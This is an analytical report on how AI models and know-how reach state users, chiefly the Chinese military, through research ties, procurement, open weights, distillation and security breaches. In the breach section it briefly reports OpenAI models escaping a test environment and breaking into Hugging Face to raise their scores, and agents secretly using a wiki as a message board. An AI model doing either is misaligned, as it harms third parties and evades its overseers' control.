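In 2019 the laboratory's choice of partners drew criticism. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) carried an Agence France-Presse report that the laboratory's researchers had written at least three papers in a year with scholars from the National University of Defence Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. The topics included face analysis and machine reading, in which a computer extracts meaning from text. Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the methods "could very well be contributing" to the repression of minorities in Xinjiang. Microsoft replied that its staff did fundamental research with leading scholars worldwide, complied with American and local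 laws, and published the results for everyone's benefit.

The defence has some force, because the papers were public and anyone, including the Chinese armed forces, could have read them without taking part. Yu Zhou, a professor at Vassar College, added that the laboratory tended to work on long-term questions some way from practical use.

Co-authors who work together for months also discuss things they don't publish, such as code, abandoned ideas and plans for the next project. The university belongs to the armed forces, so its scholars' names on the papers show that a state body received at least the published work, and perhaps more. Legarda's concern about Xinjiang is a claim of exposure, since the report gives no case of the police using these methods.

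ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities* criticises the 2019 coverage for not linking to the papers. Its editor, Jeffrey Ding, also argues that American security benefits from access to research networks like this one, and that some leakage comes with that access. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks the leakage did far too much harm to justify the access. It says Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state. The two sides agree that know-how moved in both directions, but nobody has measured how much moved either way. Counting the laboratory's alumni would be a poor measure of the loss, because talented people who spent three years there would have learned a good deal elsewhere.

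By 2022 the laboratory had stopped taking interns from several Chinese universities with defence links. Microsoft now says it blocks hiring from and working with universities affiliated with China's military, and that it restricts the laboratory's work on facial recognition, quantum computing and synthetic media. The New York Times reported that researchers in China were also kept off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4.

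*Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard from August 2026, reports that Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to move some of its best people instead. In 2024 the company offered 1,000 top engineers in China a transfer abroad, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology firms, where they could do leading research and stay near their families. The restrictions prevented joint papers with military universities, but they may also have pushed experienced staff towards Chinese employers. The laboratory still has offices in Beijing and Shanghai, as well as newer ones in Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

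### Counting joint papers

Other American and European institutions have similar ties. A report announced in the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) found that two state-backed Chinese laboratories had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. That total shows how much contact there was, but it includes papers on surveillance cameras and crop disease alike, and it doesn't show which co-author contributed the important idea.

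Counts of this kind can also include partners recorded by mistake. *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that OpenAlex checked 2.5 million affiliations it had recorded for 192 organisations on government watch lists and found 6,191 that belonged to somebody else. For example, a Japanese engineering company's "System Equipments" division had been matched to a Chinese firm on an American export-control list. The errors made up about a quarter of one per cent of the entries, so they would barely affect a large total, but a single error can delay a researcher's grant or lead to an inquiry. OpenAlex advises analysts to read the affiliation printed on the paper before drawing conclusions.

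### How quickly rivals catch up

Keeping an advance secret would be worth a lot if it stayed exclusive for years, but there are few good measurements of how long advances stay exclusive. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company told American officials, before releasing its first reasoning model, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, so the low end of OpenAI's estimate was about right.

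DeepSeek did publish R1's method and weights, and Alibaba released its comparable QwQ-32B about six weeks later. The difference between the two intervals doesn't establish that publication cut the time needed to catch up by about two-thirds, because it could have other causes. Nobody outside the companies knows when either project began, and Alibaba had already released an earlier version of QwQ in November 2024. Both firms may also have trained on a rival's outputs, though DeepSeek denies doing so for R1.

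### The dispute over publishing less

American laboratories have nevertheless become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Companies have an obvious reason to hold back research, because their closest competitors are often in the same city. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and within a year OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it.

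That example also supports the case for openness, because the United States gained an industry even though Google gave a competitor an advantage. Those who favour publishing argue that the country with the most chips, engineers and investment can make the most of any new idea, including its own. Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit researchers who want credit for their work. In a Hoover Institution interview, Amy Zegart said that most American companies "think they're creating a moat", and that DeepSeek's decision to publish suggests this strategy is failing.

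The argument for openness was stronger when American institutions were further ahead. It also depends on the paper, which a policy of publishing everything or nothing doesn't take into account. A discovery that is useful only on an enormous cluster helps American companies most, because they have the chips. But if a method achieves the same result with half the compute, it is most useful to a laboratory that can't buy enough chips, which under the present export controls is probably a Chinese one.

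Ideas also now flow to America from Chinese papers and models. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Qwen, so cutting contact could deprive American researchers of useful work. According to Caixin Global (2026), NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it could not review or publish papers from people representing organisations under American sanctions, which affected several Chinese technology groups and caused a backlash among Chinese academics. The rule as announced restricted who could submit papers but did not stop sanctioned companies from reading published ones.

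## Military papers and procurement notices: commercial models in state use

Chinese military institutes write papers, file patents and advertise for suppliers, and some of these documents name the commercial AI model involved. Such a document can directly establish that an AI capability reached the state, because state researchers or buyers are describing their own activities.

### From a model's name to a state user

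A researcher first searches papers, patents and tenders for a model's name or a general term such as 大模型 ("large model"), then confirms who wrote or issued each document. An author at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, works for the armed forces. A paper from a public university with defence links is weaker evidence that the PLA has the model, because its author may not work for the armed forces.

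If a PLA unit advertises for a translation system built on DeepSeek, the advertisement shows that the unit wanted one. A later notice naming the winning bidder shows that the unit agreed to buy one. A delivery record or an account from the unit would be needed to prove that anyone used the system. Researchers who report experiments on a model must have had access to it, though perhaps only in a laboratory.

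*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. According to the paper, the requests don't show whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was often buying prototypes.

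The search terms affect the counts. In their earlier study of contract awards, McFaul and colleagues first searched for terms such as "face recognition", "swarm" and "large model". The list named one Chinese model, Huawei's PanGu, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. A second list, applied to project titles, included words as broad as "data" and "experiment". An OpenAI model also classified each notice, and a person decided the cases where its classification differed from the keyword result. The study counted self-driving vehicles and data processing as AI-related work, so its totals are weak evidence of how many contracts involved a language model.

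### ChatBIT and Meta's Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had turned Meta's Llama into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. At least two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama further on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions. The researchers did not say in their paper whether the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service.

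The reports are unclear about which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but say that Meta released it in February 2023, which is when the original Llama came out. Sunny Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also mentions Llama 2 but cites the original model's paper and its training set of one trillion tokens. The original is therefore more likely. Meta gave the original's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and someone leaked them about a week later, whereas Llama 2 was available to anyone who accepted its licence. If ChatBIT's developers used a leaked copy of the original, the case is partly about a failure to control the weights.

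ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue should do well on that kind of test when the questions are military. Press accounts made the result sound more impressive by saying that the competition ChatBIT beat was about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

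Meta's licence prohibited military use. Molly Montgomery, Meta's public policy director, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison understates what the researchers could have achieved, because Meta had already done the expensive training. Rawat and colleagues, for example, substantially improved a small model's maths with about 1,000 answers from a stronger one.

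Other papers came from state companies and the police. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar, and reported that their system's score in a simulation rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco explored using the model to control simulated forces in training exercises. Police researchers studied using Llama to summarise reports and classify incidents.

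### DeepSeek and Qwen in military notices

By 2025 most of the models named in the PLA's notices were Chinese. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post that October found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The same month, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, or several million over six months, so these documents were a tiny share of the total.

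McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying those models", but their evidence for this consists of requests, and they acknowledge that it doesn't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

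In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report that added more models to the record. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an October 2024 notice requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. A May 2026 document named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and required all four to work without an internet connection. The committees did not identify any real operation that relied on DeepSeek.

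| Study | Documents | Period covered | Commercial models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards | 2023–2024 | No count by model |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests | 2023–2024 | DeepSeek among others; no count |
| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | About two years to October 2025 | DeepSeek in 12 tenders from 2025, Qwen in one |
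| Cheung and Lau | PLA procurement notices | Six months of 2025 | DeepSeek in "dozens" |
| House committees, in IANS | PLA procurement notices | October 2024 to July 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax; no total reported |

The studies probably overlap, so adding these counts together would be a mistake. IANS describes a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise hacking. The notice specified DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui published in March 2025, so the army may have advertised one project twice.

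One request also suggests that American open weights are still in use under a Chinese name. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". DeepSeek built the 70B model in its R1 family by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that model, it was planning to use a model derived from Llama a year after the ChatBIT paper.

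Military papers are better evidence of interest in a model than of how well it works. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, experts at a PLA artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3, though they warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions are the same size, so either the experts were comparing other versions or someone misunderstood the models.

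Some evidence of use is direct testimony. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, though he didn't say it had contributed to any particular aircraft. Police forces are also testing DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video and help officers on patrol. Cheung and Lau report that most of these projects are still pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

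### Who wins the contracts

Private companies have won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computing equipment around Huawei's chips and is allowed to work on classified projects. McFaul and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI contracts more generally. Among organisations that had won at least two, companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state firms or research institutions did.

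The 2,090 award notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, a modest average of about $256,000 each. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the figure in the study is 16 per cent).

Contracts for DeepSeek-based systems usually go to suppliers that build around weights they can download for free, so the awards don't establish the State Department's claim that DeepSeek willingly helped the military.

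The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed. The visitors could have been buying a product, asking for help or inspecting the firm.

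### Chinese military researchers and American models

Chinese military researchers have used American models whose weights are secret, as well as Llama, whose weights were available to download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more.

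The clearest case involves PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished model could run entirely inside military networks. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, but the article says they used GPT-3.5 on "sensitive" military code, so it is unclear how secret the code was.

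This is good evidence that a state received AI capabilities, because a military unit reported using an American company's outputs to build its own system. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.

Researchers at the North University of China, a public university close to the defence industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media. Anthropic said that it doesn't offer commercial access in China and that it monitors for violations.

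Some of the 80 documents describe distillation only as a way to shrink a model, so not all of them are cases of copying from American companies. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology compressed an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the article doesn't connect that model with an American firm.

### Microsoft's sales to Israel's military

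A lawful sale can leave better evidence, because the seller has contracts and may confirm them. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a three-year, $133 million contract with Microsoft that began in 2021. It also reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military got OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

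In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft Azure to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited this and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had cut off some services to one unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). These reportedly included storage and AI services (Crouse 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*).

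Microsoft confirms that a foreign defence ministry was its customer and had AI services, so there is no need to infer that a state received them. It is less certain what those services did. Smith said that Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and that it had used the company's own business records without looking at the customer's content. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* went further, saying the review had "confirmed" that the unit was using Microsoft's AI and cloud tools for mass surveillance.

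The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. In a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources said that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

### Whether the model mattered

If Unit 8200 could move to Amazon, Microsoft's technology was useful but replaceable. The PLA also treats models as interchangeable in some notices. In a July request for help with medical records, it would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. ChatBIT's developers also had an alternative to Llama. Alibaba released a Qwen model of about the same size in September 2023, months before their paper appeared. To measure how much Llama helped, researchers would have to build the same chatbot on Qwen and compare the two, and no one has published such a comparison.

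Public documents also give a skewed picture of what an army does. The PLA publishes requests partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so small experiments are likely to be overrepresented and its most important systems may be missing. Probasco and colleagues' dataset contains no request for a major weapons system. The original notices are no longer online, and the study omits citations to individual documents because they are sensitive. Only other researchers can ask for the sources, so most readers can't check the quotations.

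### The argument over open-weight release

Those who want limits on open-weight models argue that a developer can't withdraw one after releasing it. Microsoft could switch off a subscription, but Meta could only object to ChatBIT. Cheung calls Llama's ban on military use a "paper tiger". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also used ChatBIT to argue that open release carries a significant security risk, because people can adapt a model for purposes its developer prohibits. The risk grows as models become more capable. The House committees say that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They say that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

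Opponents reply that the PLA would use another model. William Hannas of CSET told Reuters, in its story on the Llama papers, that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". The opponents' argument has grown stronger as Chinese models have improved. Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market, and a rule for American developers would not remove DeepSeek or Qwen from the PLA's servers. Even the House committees, which are alarmed by Chinese open models, recommend building an American alternative. They worry mainly that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese models, so they focus less on what the PLA could do with a strong American one.

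Open release also helps the developer's own government. Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama, even though Llama's licence excluded military applications (Fortune, 2024).

The case for a limit depends on how far an American model is ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model at release. Withholding a model no better than Qwen would barely affect the PLA, but withholding one a year ahead could deny it a real advantage, provided the developer also kept the weights from leaking and stopped Chinese labs from training on the model's answers.

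## Security reviews and breaches: what weak protection does and does not show

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret still has to stop people from stealing them. Discussions of how well AI companies do this usually rely on a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND drew it up after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. A company's place on the scale is a judgement about which attackers it could probably keep out. A poor rating is therefore evidence that the company's weights are vulnerable to theft, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen them.

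### RAND's routes and levels

RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software, stealing passwords or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve a supplier, a bribed or blackmailed employee, or physical entry to the data centre. The list also includes distillation. Strong protection against one route does little against the others, so a company with excellent network security could still lose the weights to an employee.

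The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single attempt was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. They thought states, but not criminals or amateurs, could probably use eight of the routes. RAND used these scores and further advice from the experts to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each named for the attackers it should probably stop.

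| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one attack | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Regular software updates, a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Two independent layers of security, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
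| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Eight layers, weights kept off outside networks except when serving customers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the file is so large. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice.

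The scale is least certain at the levels that matter most for theft by states. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best hackers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also said that the levels were not a formal standard, so a claim that a company is "at SL3" is an opinion about a long list of measures.

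Know-how is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to research ideas and identifies 44 routes by which they could leak. A valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data doesn't help. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. RAND thinks most leading developers may already take the measures required at the lower levels. The higher levels could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which would make ordinary research much harder.

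### Where the labs stand

In their own documents, AI companies mostly promise protection against criminals, not states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its new measures as protecting the weights against non-state threats. Its standard explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. Elon Musk's xAI has said it can keep its models from a "motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommends up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but this recommendation doesn't show what level the company has reached.

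Anthropic's policy has since become more ambitious. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 to the whole industry. But according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders, and states using newly discovered flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company said that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

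On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says both were below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed how the assessments were described and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not verify the report.

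Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because outside reviewers can miss a company's defences, though they can just as easily miss its weaknesses. But the objection matters mainly for SL3, which concerns criminals and insiders. Anthropic and its critics agree about states, even though the company had a commercial reason to say otherwise. Both sides would also find it hard to dismiss RAND's scale, because the acknowledgements in its 2024 report include Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, and Anne Neuberger, a former White House official who told the Financial Times that the labs should be required to do more.

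The ratings may also be slightly out of date. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes make theft harder now but can't undo any that happened before April.

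### Known breaches and leaks

In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where its employees discussed their work. Woollacott covered the intrusion in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* after the New York Times revealed it in July 2024. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, though the public has only the company's word for who the hacker was.

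The table lists this and other publicly known cases, apart from thefts by departing employees such as Linwei Ding.

| Date | Company | What got out | Who was responsible | How it became known | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Technical details from staff discussions | A hacker, believed to be a private individual | Press report, over a year later | None known |
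| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the first Llama model | Someone unidentified | The file appeared online | None known |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Microsoft | Staff emails, then some source code | The hacking group Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft disclosed it | Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Western governments |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | An employee of a customer | The file appeared online | None known |
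| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Possibly customers' stored passwords and keys | Unidentified | The company disclosed it | None known |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Names and email addresses of business users | Someone who broke into a supplier, Mixpanel | OpenAI disclosed it | None known |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of its programming agent | Anthropic, by accident | A researcher noticed it | None |
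| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Access to its infrastructure | Two OpenAI models during a test | The companies disclosed it | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Access to its systems | Three security researchers in India | Press report | None reported |

The two leaks of weights needed no sophisticated attack, because Llama was already in the hands of outside researchers and Mistral's model was already with early customers. Once the files were online, any government could download them. RAND counts at least one of the leaks, and arguably both, as involving a model among the most capable of its time.

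The Microsoft intrusion is the clearest public case of a state getting into a major AI company. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. But it said the hackers began by searching for what the company knew about them, and it did not report the loss of any model. In 2009, hackers operating from China stole intellectual property from Google. Both cases show that capable states can break into well-defended technology companies, but not that the hackers were looking for AI models.

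AI now makes break-ins easier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got into OpenAI with Claude's help. If three people could do that, a state's hackers probably could too, although getting into one of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to find information that would raise their test scores, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). In 2024, RAND defined its attackers by how many people and how much money they could use. An attack that needed ten professionals then may need fewer now, so a company might have to improve its security just to stay at the same level.

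Researchers also find weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let researchers move one model's reasoning into another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Despite the article's title, this shows only that the systems were vulnerable, not that China stole anything.

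A news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

### Claims that the labs are already penetrated

Some people believe such thefts have happened anyway. The best-known insider to argue this is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading labs treated security as "an afterthought" and were in effect handing their main secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months they would leak the breakthroughs needed for human-level AI.

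Aschenbrenner wrote under his own name and had seen OpenAI's security from the inside, so he is a good source on how weak it was. He inferred his claim about China from the value of the secrets, the poor protection and the skill of Chinese spies, and didn't describe a particular theft. The 24-month period in his prediction ended in June 2026 without public confirmation of a leak, but a successful spy would not have announced it, so the prediction is almost impossible to check.

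After the 2023 intrusion, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the dismissal was political. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security, including the 2023 incident, which it said it had dealt with before he joined. Both sides had a grievance, but neither disputes that the intrusion happened.

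In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. The report argued that the leading AI labs and their data centres were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and had probably been penetrated already. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote it, said they had spoken to more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special-forces soldiers and lab staff, most of whom are unnamed. Time magazine reported that one of them, a former OpenAI researcher, had described two weaknesses that could have let someone steal model weights, one of which the company had known about for months without fixing it. OpenAI told Time that the claims seemed "outdated" and did not reflect its current practices.

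The interviews are reasonable evidence that the labs had weaknesses, since people who work in a place know where its security is poor. They are much weaker evidence that China had gained access, because readers can't tell whether any of the 100 specialists knew of an actual theft or whether they had all inferred one from the same weaknesses. Rosen and Neuberger, who speak on the record, make the more limited claim that the labs are not ready to defend against a capable state.

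### What silence is worth

A company may keep quiet about a theft, as OpenAI did in 2023. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company also waited weeks before disclosing that its agents had used the wiki as a message board. The law does little to change this. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to report thefts of weights to regulators within days, but not to the public.

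A company may also not know that it has been breached. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against misuse. This shows how long a fault can last even at a company that looks for faults, though the gap was not a break-in. RAND says that most skilled long-term intruders stay in a network for years before being found. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

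The lack of a confirmed theft proves little. Suppose each theft has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. One theft then has an 80 per cent chance of staying hidden, and three have about a 51 per cent chance of all staying hidden (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 20 per cent rate is only an illustration, so the table also shows two other rates.

| Number of thefts | Chance that all stay hidden if each is 50% likely to become public | If 20% likely | If 5% likely |
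|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

The calculation assumes that each theft becomes public independently of the others. If one agency used the same method three times, so that either all the thefts became public or none did, a 20 per cent disclosure rate would give an 80 per cent chance that none did, instead of 51 per cent. Recent thefts have also had less time to become public.

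Silence is still some evidence against theft. In 500 of 1,000 imagined worlds, a state has stolen weights three times, and in the other 500 no state has stolen any. All 500 worlds without a theft are silent, and at the 20 per cent rate, so are about 256 of the worlds with three thefts. Thefts therefore took place in about 256 of the 756 silent worlds, or 34 per cent. Someone who began with an estimate of 50 per cent would lower it to 34 per cent. At the 5 per cent rate, the estimate would fall only to 46 per cent.

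The same reasoning shows why the absence of any sign of theft is not evidence of theft. People who are sure the labs have lost their weights sometimes argue that a good intelligence service would leave no trace, so finding none is to be expected. But leaving aside false reports, there would also be no trace if nothing had been stolen, and some thefts do leave one. Finding no trace can therefore lower the estimated probability of theft a little or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

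Weak security should raise the starting estimate of how likely a theft is, because an easy theft is more likely than a hard one. How much it should raise the estimate depends on whether any state has tried. A standard operation could be enough against a lab at SL3, and RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 of those a year. The effort is therefore unlikely to have deterred them, even though RAND notes that the most advanced states rarely carry out their most elaborate operations and may save those for military secrets. A better reason to doubt that a state has tried is that it could download models only some months behind the best, at no risk.

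## Claims that intelligence agencies directed or allowed transfers

When a company protects its secrets badly, people readily suspect that an intelligence agency was involved in any loss. "Involved" can mean that a foreign agency directed the transfer or that a domestic agency allowed it. If an engineer in San Francisco copies a model's weights for a foreign intelligence officer who pays for them, the foreign agency directed the transfer, and the FBI may have known nothing about it. If FBI agents had watched the engineer for months and deliberately let him board a plane with the file, a domestic agency allowed the transfer. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

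### Accusations against foreign services

The most contested accusation concerns Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported on a classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which indicated that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The story became a political crisis because press reports also said she had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. Nvidia's board removed him in November, and he returned after President Trump pushed for his reinstatement.

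American officials agree on the underlying facts but disagree about what they mean, according to *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The FBI assesses that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA says the intelligence does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed any to China, but allows that new evidence may emerge. Some officials think her contact with the MSS is itself a sign that she cooperated. The CIA offers the more ordinary explanation that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence authorities. China denies the espionage allegations, and Reuters could not reach her.

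Contact with the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would not by itself show that she was a recruited agent, because any Chinese executive who handled large numbers of scarce chips might have had such contact. To show that the ministry ran the shipments, investigators would need to know what it told her to do about them.

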